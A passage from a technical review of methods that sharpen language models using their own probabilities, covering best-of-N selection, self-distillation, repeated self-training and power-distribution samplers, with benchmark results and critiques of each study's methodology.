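| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 70% | 62% | 71% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, physics | 15% | 33% | 26% | 29% | 100% |

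On MATH, all of these scores left a large gap to pass@50. Huang and colleagues take the high pass@50 figures as a sign that a better self-reward could achieve more. This is reasonable for MATH and GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. For multiple-choice questions, pass@50 is almost uninformative, because random guessing among four options would almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 50 attempts.

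Accuracy and log-probability usually stopped rising once N reached 10 or 20. One reason to expect this is that, with 10 samples, the selected response ranks above 91% of the model's responses on average, so further samples can improve its rank only slightly. Most of the benefit therefore takes far fewer than 50 samples, but drawing thousands would be unlikely to close the gap to pass@k.

### When selection made answers worse

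Selection by log-probability lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 70% to 62%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to short responses. A bare answer has few tokens, so it can be more probable than any particular worked solution. But models solve problems more reliably when they write out the steps, so the bare answer is more likely to be wrong.

More samples make this problem worse. Suppose a model skips the working in 2% of its responses, and these responses are always the most probable. Best-of-10 returns one of them 18% of the time, and best-of-50 returns one 64% of the time.

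Dividing the log-probability by length fixed the problem for GPT-3.5, raising its accuracy on GSM8K to 71%. But for Phi-3.5 Mini on MATH, it removed the gain, lowering accuracy from 74% back to 68%. The normalised score did better than plain log-probability in 28 of the 42 combinations.

Huang and colleagues' other explanation for falling accuracy is that a weak model's probabilities are a poor guide to quality. Their example is Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy on college biology fell from 62% with greedy decoding to 53% with log-probability selection. Low starting accuracy cannot fully explain the drop, because Mistral-7B also scored 62% on biology with greedy decoding, and log-probability selection raised its accuracy to 69%. Mistral also gained on MATH, where it started at only 23%. Llama's samples did contain useful information, since a majority vote over them raised its biology accuracy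 to 69%, but the probability of each text was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct.

The choice of baseline can also make a gain look larger than it is. The experiment's biggest improvement was Llama's on college physics, where log-probability selection raised accuracy by 127%. But greedy decoding had scored only 15%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. With selection, the model reached 33%, only modestly better than chance. The mean change across all 42 combinations is 5%, or 2% without Llama's physics result.

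A single sample at temperature 1 is a weak baseline for a different reason. The model may pick a poor token at any step, and the risk adds up over a long response. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 200-token response goes wrong about 18% of the time. Selecting a more probable response removes many of these errors, but greedy decoding can avoid them too.

### Tests on newer models

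The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Zenn and Geiping tested newer models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. They compared eight decoding methods, including best-of-N by log-probability with 8, 16 and 32 samples. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable responses raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, suggest that probability-based scores mostly measure how fluent each step is, because shuffling a solution's steps before scoring it had little effect on average selection accuracy.

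A more sophisticated measure of confidence may not do much better. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) selected answers using a probe, a small predictor that estimates from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The paper tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B on four sets of factual questions. With 32 samples per question, the probe beat majority voting in three of the eight combinations of model and question set and lost in five, mostly by about one percentage point or less.

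More samples again brought little improvement. On the TriviaQA questions, going from 16 to 32 samples raised Qwen3-14B's pass@N from 86.0% to 87.9% and the accuracy of majority voting from 76.8% to 77.1%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The gap between pass@N and the accuracy of both selection methods was proportionally much larger on SimpleQA, a harder set. Qwen3-14B produced at least one correct answer for 24.6% of those questions, but the probe selected a correct answer for only 7.4% and majority voting for 7.7%.

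## Training a model on its own selected samples

Best-of-N draws N samples for every question, but training can make this a one-time step. The model generates and selects responses in advance, then learns to produce similar ones in a single attempt. Researchers call this amortisation. For example, drawing 50 samples for each of 10,000 training prompts takes 500,000 samples. If the trained model then does as well with one sample as the original did with 50, it uses 49 fewer samples per question, which offsets the initial 500,000 after a little over 10,000 questions.

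Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both need a set of prompts but no correct answers.

### Fine-tuning on the best of N

The fine-tuning method has four steps:

1. Collect n prompts.
2. Draw N responses to each prompt from the base model and score them with a self-reward, such as log-probability.
3. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt and discard the rest.
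4. Fine-tune the model to make the kept responses as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π(y|x) over the n pairs of prompt and response.

Step 4 is the same procedure developers use to train models on human-written answers. With enough prompts, the model learns to imitate the best-of-N distribution.

### Reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward

Fine-tuning ignores how far the winning response beat the others. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its responses earn a higher average reward, can use the scores themselves. Here the reward is the response's log-probability under a frozen copy of the base model, and a penalty discourages the trained model from moving too far from that copy. Training maximises

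average of log π_base(y|x) − β × KL(π‖π_base)

where π is the model in training. A smaller β weakens the penalty and gives a sharper result. The best possible solution is the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β, which the next section derives. In the two-step example, β = 1 squares every probability before rescaling, which raises the top response from 0.36 to 0.59. With β = 1/3, the exponent is 4 and the top response reaches 0.89. These figures are almost the same as those for best-of-2 and best-of-5.

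Huang and colleagues solve this problem with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. They draw two responses, y and y′, to each prompt from the base model, then train π so that

β × [log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_base(y′|x))]

is as close as possible to

log π_base(y|x) − log π_base(y′|x)

Suppose the base model makes y about 7.4 times as probable as y′, a difference of 2 in log-probability. With β = 0.5, the bracket should equal 4, so training should multiply this probability ratio by e⁴, or about 55. The trained model would then make y about 400 times as probable as y′. This method needs only two samples per prompt but many more prompts.

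### How the cost depends on coverage

Neither method can reliably learn to give a response that never appears in the samples. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of the task by a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1/π_base(y*|x)

where y* is the most probable response to prompt x. The quantity being averaged is the expected number of samples before y* first appears.

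Hard prompts dominate this average. If y* has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, C is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, and the hard half contributes 50 of that. It would be a mistake to infer from the average probability of y*, which is 0.255, that about four samples are enough. Even rare prompts can matter. If one prompt in a thousand had a y* with probability one in a million, those prompts alone would add 1,000 to C.

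Huang and colleagues then ask how many samples any method would need if it could only sample from the base model and read off the probabilities of those samples. They count a prompt as a success if the trained model gives y* a probability above 1/2, and they allow failure on a fraction ε of prompts. In the worst case, the total number of samples must be at least on the order of

C × log|Π| / ε²

up to a logarithmic factor. Π is the set of models that training could produce, and log|Π| measures how much the training data has to determine. "Worst case" means that some set of models is this hard to sharpen, though others may be easier.

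Fine-tuning on best-of-N comes close to this limit. With the stricter goal of giving y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of

C × log|Π| / (δε²)

samples, again up to logarithmic factors. The extra 1/δ matters little, because a δ just below 1/2 is enough for greedy decoding to find y*.

The ε² arises because a lower failure rate requires both more prompts and more samples per prompt. The number of prompts grows with 1/ε and the number of samples per prompt grows with C/ε, so halving ε quadruples the total number of samples.

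The factor C/ε follows from the definition of C. At most a fraction ε of prompts can have a y* with probability below ε/C, since otherwise those prompts alone would raise the average of 1/π_base(y*|x) above C. For all other prompts, a small multiple of C/ε samples will usually include y*. With C = 51 and ε = 0.1, that is a small multiple of 510 samples. In the example above, a few hundred are enough because every y* has a probability of at least 0.01.

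Varying the number of samples by prompt improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. The model's own probabilities show when to stop. Once a response with probability above 0.5 has appeared, sampling can stop because no other response can be more probable. If the best response so far has probability 0.01, a more probable one could easily not have been sampled yet.

For long responses, C is very large because even the most probable text has a tiny probability. The looser definition of sharpening requires considerably less coverage.

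### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee for fine-tuning assumes realisability, meaning that some model in Π reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly. This is a strong assumption, because a language model must choose its early tokens before writing the later ones. In the max-cut example, a model that always gave the most probable response would have to work out the best division of the network while writing its first tokens. The base model for that example is simple, but a model of similar size might be unable to do this, even with more training data.

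Reinforcement learning needs a similar assumption about the power distribution. The guarantee also requires a margin, meaning that on every prompt, y* must be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other response. Without a margin, two responses can receive almost the same reward, and training does little to separate them. Making y* ten times as probable as the runner-up takes an exponent of about 231 if y* starts out 1% more probable, and about 24 if it starts out 10% more probable. The number of samples in the bound grows with 1/γ².

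Small margins are likely in long texts, where replacing one word with a synonym may barely change the probability. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

The DPO variant also needs good coverage, in a stronger form that must hold for every model in Π. Huang and colleagues show that exploration can remove this requirement. They use XPO, an algorithm that generates new responses during training and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar ones. The number of responses it needs depends on how well the rewards for some responses predict the rewards for others. If responses share a simple structure, the algorithm can infer which ones are probable without relying on the base model to produce them by chance.

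Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes each response by d known features and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is the list of features and θ is a list of weights. The coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with d, but the amount of exploration needed grows only polynomially. They call the example "quite stylized", however, and anyone who knew θ could sharpen the model immediately by multiplying every weight by the same number. The result still requires a margin, and no one has proved that large neural networks have a comparable structure.

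### What fine-tuning achieved

Huang and colleagues tested only the fine-tuning method. They drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1, kept the most probable one, and trained the model on these selected responses with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then drew single samples at temperature 1 from the trained model and compared their accuracy with that of greedy decoding from the original model. The reported changes in accuracy are relative and averaged over three random seeds.

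| Model and dataset | Change in accuracy over greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | +19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, ProntoQA | +12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +8.9% ± 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, GSM8K | +1.8% ± 0.6 |

Greedy decoding is a demanding baseline because it usually beats a single sample at temperature 1, but other parts of the comparison favour the method. To save computation, Huang and colleagues tested only combinations for which best-of-N had looked especially promising. They also tried several training settings and reported results from the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that did best during training.

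Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the result, because a checkpoint can win partly through lucky measurement error. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best would look about three points better than it is. Real checkpoints are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the bias is probably smaller. Averaging over three seeds does not remove the bias, because each seed's figure is already a maximum. If the checkpoint was chosen by accuracy, the choice also used correct answers, even though the training did not.

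The GSM8K gain is small enough that this bias could explain it, especially since accuracy fluctuated a lot during that run. Mistral's gain is also uncertain. Its accuracy fell sharply at the start and took about 90% of the training steps to recover. If it started near the 23% it scored in the selection experiment, a relative gain of 8.9% is only about two percentage points. The Phi gains on MATH and ProntoQA are too large to dismiss in this way.

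Huang and colleagues also report that the trained Phi model did not fully reach the accuracy of best-of-N, which suggests that training did not capture all the benefit of selection. This shortfall is hard to reconcile with their earlier figures for MATH, where selection raised Phi's accuracy by only about 9%, so the two experiments probably used different questions. In a further test on MATH, increasing N from 10 to 50 modestly improved the trained model.

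### Distilling the power distribution

Three methods from 2024, BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-N, had already trained models to imitate best-of-N. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the output of a system that uses more compute. All three methods used scores from an external reward, so they do not test whether a model can improve from its own probabilities alone.

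Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use no external reward. They start from the reinforcement-learning objective above and show that maximising it is the same as minimising KL(q‖π_α), where q is the model in training and π_α is the power distribution. This divergence is an average over responses from q, so the model must keep generating new responses as it changes. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_α‖q) leaves the ideal solution unchanged but makes it an average over responses from π_α, which can be collected in advance. The resulting method, power self-distillation, is simple:

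1. Draw a response to each training prompt from an approximation of the power distribution. The sampler repeatedly rewrites the end of a draft and accepts or rejects each rewrite according to its probability.
2. Store the prompts and responses.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on them.

Tomihari and Sato prove that training a model on exact samples from its power distribution produces a sharpened model as the number of examples and the exponent grow. The coverage coefficient does not appear in their bound, but obtaining those exact samples is still the hard part.

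They also prove that the trained copy (the student) keeps much of the teacher's gain if it imitates the power distribution closely enough. When the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the student's gain is at least the teacher's gain minus √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence of the teacher from the student. If the teacher gains 20 percentage points and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the student gains at least 10. At 0.08 nats, the guaranteed gain is zero. A divergence that low is hard to achieve over hundreds of tokens, so the evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments. Whether the teacher gains anything depends on how its confidence relates to correctness.

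The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an exponent of 4, and 500 training problems from MATH, none of which were in the test set, MATH500. Ordinary decoding means sampling at temperature 1, and low-temperature decoding at 0.25.

| Model | Decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 50.8% |
| Original | low temperature | 68.3% |
| Original | power sampling | 71.4% |
| Distilled | ordinary | 64.3% |
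| Distilled | low temperature | 72.2% |

Under ordinary decoding, distillation raised accuracy by 13.5 points, but lowering the original model's temperature raised it by 17.5 points with no training. At low temperature, distillation raised accuracy by 3.9 points. When Tomihari and Sato drew four responses at low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the original model scored 75.6% and the distilled one 76.8%, a difference of six questions out of 500.

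Distillation also improved accuracy under ordinary decoding in the other combinations of model and task, but by varying amounts. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, while Phi-3.5 Mini rose only from 44.9% to 47.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Phi rose from 54.9% to 63.4% after training on prompts from a different programming dataset. The paper does not report the original model's accuracy at low temperature for these combinations, so lowering the temperature may have produced part of each gain without training. It does give that baseline for a Llama-based model on MATH500, where the gain at low temperature was 2.8 points.

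On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model may mainly have learned to finish with a usable answer.

After distillation, the model needs only one ordinary pass per response, which takes much less computation than power sampling. Generating the teacher's responses to 500 prompts took more than a day on one GPU for each model and dataset, or about three minutes or more per response, and fine-tuning took less than an hour. Distillation therefore reduces total GPU time once the model has answered roughly 500 questions that would otherwise have used power sampling.

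Tomihari and Sato also tried reinforcement learning directly, using GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. This raised the self-reward but barely changed accuracy, which ranged from 49.5% to 52.2% under ordinary decoding and from 68.1% to 69.9% at low temperature, depending on β. In theory, the setting β = 0.33 has almost the same ideal solution as distillation with an exponent of 4, so the poor result is probably due more to the difficulty of the training than to the choice of target.

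On-policy distillation, in which the student learns from responses it generates during training, did no better in their test. It scored 49.6% under ordinary decoding, slightly below the original model. Each update took about 31 times as long as in power self-distillation, not counting the day or more that power self-distillation spent generating the teacher's responses. A full pass of on-policy training took about 95 minutes in total.

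*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) suggests that on-policy training can work. The student generates answers, and the method weights them using the teacher's probabilities, so that answers the power distribution favours count for more in training. If the weights become too uneven, the method replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. It uses no answer key, verifier or reward model. On MATH500, sampling one answer from the trained student achieved 94% of the gain that a power sampler with 16 candidates gave the original model.

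### Repeated rounds

A trained model can generate the data for another round of training, which is in principle very efficient. If a model has learned the best-of-10 distribution perfectly, choosing the best of 10 of its responses by the same score is equivalent to choosing the best of 100 of the original model's responses. A third round raises the equivalent to the best of 1,000, while the three rounds together use only 30 samples per prompt.

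Training a model on its own selected samples works only if the model generalises well. If a good response has probability 0.001, it appears among 10 samples for only about 1% of prompts. The model must learn from those few cases to make similar responses more likely on other prompts, and any errors it learns carry over into the next round.

Most experiments with repeated rounds of training select responses by correctness. STaR (2022) generates one solution to each question by greedy decoding and fine-tunes on those that reach the known answer. ReST-EM (2023) samples several solutions per question and keeps all the correct ones. The answer key acts as an external verifier, so both methods need labels even though the model writes all the new solutions.

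In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, HSIR, on GSM8K and on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. They first used about 1,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, to teach Qwen2.5 models to reason at length. In each round, they had the latest model generate solutions to thousands of further questions, then fine-tuned the base model afresh on the original examples and the correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy across three model sizes and both datasets.

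| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR | 62.5% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

The gains from repeated rounds shrank quickly. When Zhong and colleagues ran five rounds with the smallest model on MedQA, accuracy under both STaR and ReST-EM rose at first and then declined. Accuracy under HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. This test covered one small model and one dataset, so it does not establish when a decline would begin with other models or datasets.

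Older methods of training a model on its own selected samples may overfit to easy questions. With ten samples per question, a question the model solves 90% of the time yields an average of nine correct solutions to train on, while one it solves 5% of the time yields an average of 0.5. Even the 7B model failed to produce a correct solution for more than 500 of the MedQA training questions.

HSIR reuses failed solutions to correct this imbalance. If a failed solution states the right answer before switching to a wrong one, HSIR cuts it off there and has the model give its final answer immediately. It also discards correct solutions with repetitive reasoning, which it detects from the model's internal activations. After three rounds, responses were 42% shorter on average. But finding where to cut a failed solution requires the answer key. On a four-option exam, a rambling solution may name the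 right option by chance, so some of the reasoning HSIR keeps may be poor.

Replacing the answer key with a majority vote lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point after one round. ReST-EM averaged 66.3% with the vote and 67.2% with known answers, while HSIR averaged 68.6% and 69.2%. With the vote, new solutions can be selected without labels, but the initial examples from DeepSeek-R1 still bring in outside information.

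On MedQA, most of the apparent self-improvement seems to have depended on those examples from a stronger model. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write its own initial examples, guided by three from DeepSeek-R1. The starting accuracy was almost the same (48.7% instead of 49.0%), but one round of ReST-EM then raised it by only 1.1 points instead of 6.2, and HSIR raised it by 1.5 instead of 6.7. With 1,273 test questions, gains of one or two points could be due to chance.

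Repeated training can also damage abilities that the training data does not cover. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with IRPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 91.4% to 91.9%, while accuracy on MedQA fell from 52.6% to 41.3%. With the preference-training version of HSIR, MedQA accuracy stayed at about 53.5%.

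## Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Sharpening can be done without changing the model's weights. The power distribution is the exact optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective in the last section, and several methods try to sample from it using the base model. This avoids the damage that further training can do to the model's other abilities, but each response takes more computation.

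### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete response to an exponent α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

π_α(y|x) = π(y|x)^α / Z

Z is the sum of π(y′|x)^α over all possible responses y′. The exponent increases the probability ratios between responses without changing their order. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows, the probability of the most likely response approaches 1. In the two-step example, it exceeds 0.999 at α = 10.

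The link with reinforcement learning takes a few lines of algebra. The last section's objective was the average log-probability that the base model π gives a response, minus β times the KL divergence of the trained model from π. Call the trained model q. The divergence is the average of log q(y|x) − log π(y|x) over responses from q. Substituting this and collecting terms gives β times the average of

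(1 + 1/β) × log π(y|x) − log q(y|x)

If α = 1 + 1/β, the first term is the logarithm of π(y|x)^α, which equals Z times π_α(y|x). The objective is therefore

β × log Z − β × KL(q‖π_α)

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π_α, so the power distribution is the unique best solution. Tomihari and Sato point out that training with log-probability as the reward has the same target as sampling from the power distribution.

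### Why lowering the temperature is different

Sampling at temperature 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time and rescales at every step. In the two-step example, where A leads to four equally likely endings and B mostly to one, the two methods give nearly opposite results at α = 4:

| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
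| A, four endings together | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| B, likely ending | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| B, unlikely ending | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At the first token, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.6⁴ and B by 0.4⁴, so A wins by about five to one. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power. These powers add up to 4 × 0.15⁴, or about 0.002, for A and 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴, or about 0.017, for B, so B wins. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes this as the difference between a power of a sum and a sum of powers. For a given total probability, the sum of powers is larger when a branch has most of its probability on one response.

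Low-temperature sampling leaves out a corrective look-ahead factor for each candidate token, which is the sum of the αth powers of the probabilities of everything that could follow that token. The factor is 4 × 0.25⁴, or 0.016, for A and 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 0.656, for B. B's factor is 42 times as large, which more than cancels A's fivefold lead.

Tomihari and Sato express the factor through the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. At α = 4, this entropy is 1.39 for A's continuations and 0.14 for B's. They prove that the ratio between the two factors is always e^((α − 1) × the difference in entropy), which again gives 42 here. Because the factor depends on what comes later, no rule that uses only the next-token probabilities can reproduce the power distribution in general.

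*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) illustrates why this could help with reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for 2 + 2. With probability 0.6 it guesses immediately and is right 55% of the time. Otherwise it plans first and is right 95% of the time. A single ordinary sample is therefore right 71% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises this only to 74%, because it makes guessing more common, while sampling from the power distribution at α = 4 raises it to 86%. The example assumes that the branch with the more predictable ending is also the more accurate one. If planning led just as predictably to a wrong answer, the same exponent would make the model worse.

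### Three samplers

Computing π(y|x)^α for a given response is easy, but Z is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that uses only ratios of probabilities, in which Z cancels. Their sampler writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25. After each new block, it makes ten attempts to revise the text so far:

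1. Choose a random position and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block, again at temperature 0.25.
2. Compute (π(new)/π(old))^α × q(old)/q(new), where q is the probability of producing that text at temperature 0.25.
3. If the result is at least 1, keep the new version. Otherwise, keep it with a probability equal to the result.

The second ratio corrects for low-temperature sampling proposing some texts more often than others. Suppose the current draft in the two-step example begins with A and the rewrite is the likely B response. The first ratio, raised to the fourth power, is 33, and the second is 1.27. Their product is 42, which exceeds 1, so the sampler accepts the rewrite. It accepts the reverse change with probability 1/42. If every rewrite begins at the first token, the sampler moves from A to B in 16.5% of steps and back in 2.0%. In the long run it spends 89% of its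 time on the likely B response, which matches that response's probability under the power distribution. Ten steps after starting from a low-temperature draft, it has an 80% chance of being on that response.

Karan and Du compared the sampler with GRPO, here trained on the MATH training problems. Power sampling used neither training nor an answer key.

| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
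|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning with GRPO for both Qwen models. Most of the gain over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature (19.4 of the 25.2 points in the first row). On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO, but the GRPO models had been trained on mathematics, not programming. The 60-point lead with Phi is weak evidence of how well power sampling works, because GRPO had made that model worse at programming.

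The sampler's main drawback is the number of tokens it generates. A response of T tokens requires generating about 10 × T²/(4 × 192) tokens, which is 8.84 times as many as ordinary sampling for the average MATH500 response of 679 tokens. The multiple grows in proportion to length, so a response ten times as long would require about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor directly instead of rewriting. The factor is the average of p^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model, where p is the probability of each continuation. For A in the two-step example, p is always 0.25, so the average is 0.25³, or 0.016, as before. Their method takes the eight most probable candidates at each step, samples eight continuations of each, and multiplies each candidate's low-temperature weight by its estimated factor. To save time, it works on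 blocks of tokens and can cut the continuations short.

Dividing one noisy average by a sum of others introduces a bias inversely proportional to the number of continuations. Ji and colleagues reduce it with the jackknife, a statistical correction that recomputes the estimate with each continuation left out in turn. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.3% on average. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per question, against 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings. However, a majority vote over 16 ordinary responses scored 78.9%, slightly above GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0% on MATH500, below the sampler's 70.8%.

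The third method generates many candidates at once. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which gives each candidate a weight and updates it after every token. All 64 candidates are sampled at temperature 1/α. Azizi and colleagues prove that at this temperature the update depends only on how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were, not on which token was drawn. Candidates that pass through confident predictions therefore gain weight relative to the others.

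In the two-step example, about 53 of the 64 candidates begin with A and 11 with B. Each A candidate then receives a weight of 0.016 and each B candidate 0.656, so the B candidates hold about 90% of the total weight. In longer responses, a few candidates can soon hold almost all the weight. The algorithm then resamples, copying the heavily weighted candidates, discarding most of the rest and resetting the weights. At the end it returns one candidate at random, in proportion to weight. Without resampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76.2% to 72.6%.

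With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Power-SMC scored 71.5%, Metropolis–Hastings scored 70.6%, and choosing the most probable of 64 ordinary responses scored 67.0%. Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long as generating a single response, while Metropolis–Hastings took 28 times as long. These ratios measure only waiting time. The 64 candidates still need many times the computation of one response, but a graphics processor runs them side by side, so most of the extra computation doesn't add to a single user's wait.

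The results for programming depend heavily on the test set-up. Azizi and colleagues report 64.0% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, while Karan and Du reported 32.9%. Metropolis–Hastings adds 12 points in Azizi and colleagues' set-up and 29 in Karan and Du's, so some of the larger gain may come from answers that are easier for the grader to parse.

Models already trained with reinforcement learning gain less. Ji and colleagues' sampler raised DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's accuracy on MATH500 only from 49.2% to 50.2%, and a temperature of 0.25 lowered it to 41.2%.

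### Whether the samplers reach their target

When Ji and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, their method scored 79.3% and Metropolis–Hastings scored 56.7%. Two samplers that both drew from the power distribution would score about the same, so unless the two runs differed in some other way, at least one of the samplers was far from its target.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, conclude that none of the three gets there with a realistic amount of computation:

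- **Metropolis–Hastings** compares long stretches of text, whose log-probabilities can differ by tens of nats. At a high exponent this difference swamps the correction for how often each text is proposed. The sampler then accepts almost anything more probable, rejects almost everything else and gets stuck.
- **Look-ahead estimates** average numbers of wildly different sizes. If one continuation has a log-probability 10 nats above another's, cubing makes it about ten trillion times as important. The single most probable continuation therefore decides the estimate.
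- **Power-SMC** loses its variety. With 64 candidates, the effective number, which allows for uneven weights, fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, all the surviving candidates descended from six early versions of the text.

In each case, they argue, the method has become a search for probable text, and the exact value of α hardly matters. To test this, they built a simpler search with no weights. It writes 16 responses in parallel at temperature 0.25, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them. They also used reinforcement learning, in a method called Power-RLOO, to train models towards the power distribution. Training starts from the model at temperature 1/α, so the model only has to learn the look-ahead factor. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, then on GPQA.

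| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% / 31.4% | 75.4% / 35.1% | 41.7% / 29.4% |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2% / 32.2% | 77.0% / 36.5% | 43.8% / 28.7% |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0% / 29.7% | 76.9% / 32.6% | 45.6% / 26.5% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% / 31.9% | 76.9% / 35.8% | 46.6% / 28.0% |
| Power-RLOO | failed | 78.4% / 41.0% | 43.6% / 29.2% |

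On MATH500, the simple search with resampling came within a point of Power-SMC for all three models, which supports their explanation. On GPQA it scored below even low-temperature sampling, so the equivalence does not hold for every task. Using Qwen3 models on six benchmarks, Zenn and Geiping also found no consistent accuracy difference between best-of-N by log-probability and two power samplers.

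Training towards the target gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its lead over the next-best method is about seven questions on MATH500 and nine on GPQA. For Phi, it did no better than much simpler methods. It is also uncertain how close the trained models came to the target, because the loss equals the divergence from the power distribution minus log Z, and log Z is unknown. A falling loss therefore shows that a model is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is.

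Training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced very short, useless responses. The target favors short responses because log-probability falls with length, a pattern that *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found on every task it tested. Suppose a model gives a bare answer with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes one of a billion equally likely worked solutions. Even at α = 2, the power distribution gives the bare answer a probability of about 0.999. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoid this problem only because they fail to reach their target.

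That may also be why power self-distillation improved the same base model without collapse, since its training examples came from the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. *Sharpen Without Search* also reports gains from training towards the power distribution, so collapse is not inevitable.

When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a mild exponent, α = 1.5, pass@k on MATH500 rose for large k, while higher exponents lowered it. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct responses. The mild exponent must therefore have raised that total on some problems that the original model rarely solved. A high exponent concentrates probability on a few responses, and if those are wrong, further samples mostly repeat them.

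### Sharpening responses or sharpening answers

Even a perfect sampler can favour the wrong answer, because a probable response can have an improbable answer. In the two-step example, if the four A endings share one answer, a majority vote over many samples returns that answer. At α = 4, the power distribution gives it a probability of only 0.11, because it weights each ending separately and each is less probable than the likely B response.

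The result depends on whether probabilities are summed before or after being raised to the fourth power. If B's two endings give two other answers, summing the probability of each answer first and then raising the totals to the fourth power gives A's answer a probability of 0.89.

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) tested how response-level sharpening affects voting. They drew eight responses per problem from the base model π and compared a plain vote with one that weights each response by π(y|x)³. Since π already generated the responses, the weighted vote imitates a plain vote over samples from the power distribution at α = 4. They used three models and three benchmarks: BigCodeBench for programming, LiveAoPSBench for competition mathematics and PHYSICS for university-level physics. For programs, where exact matches are rare, the vote selects a response similar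 to many of the others.

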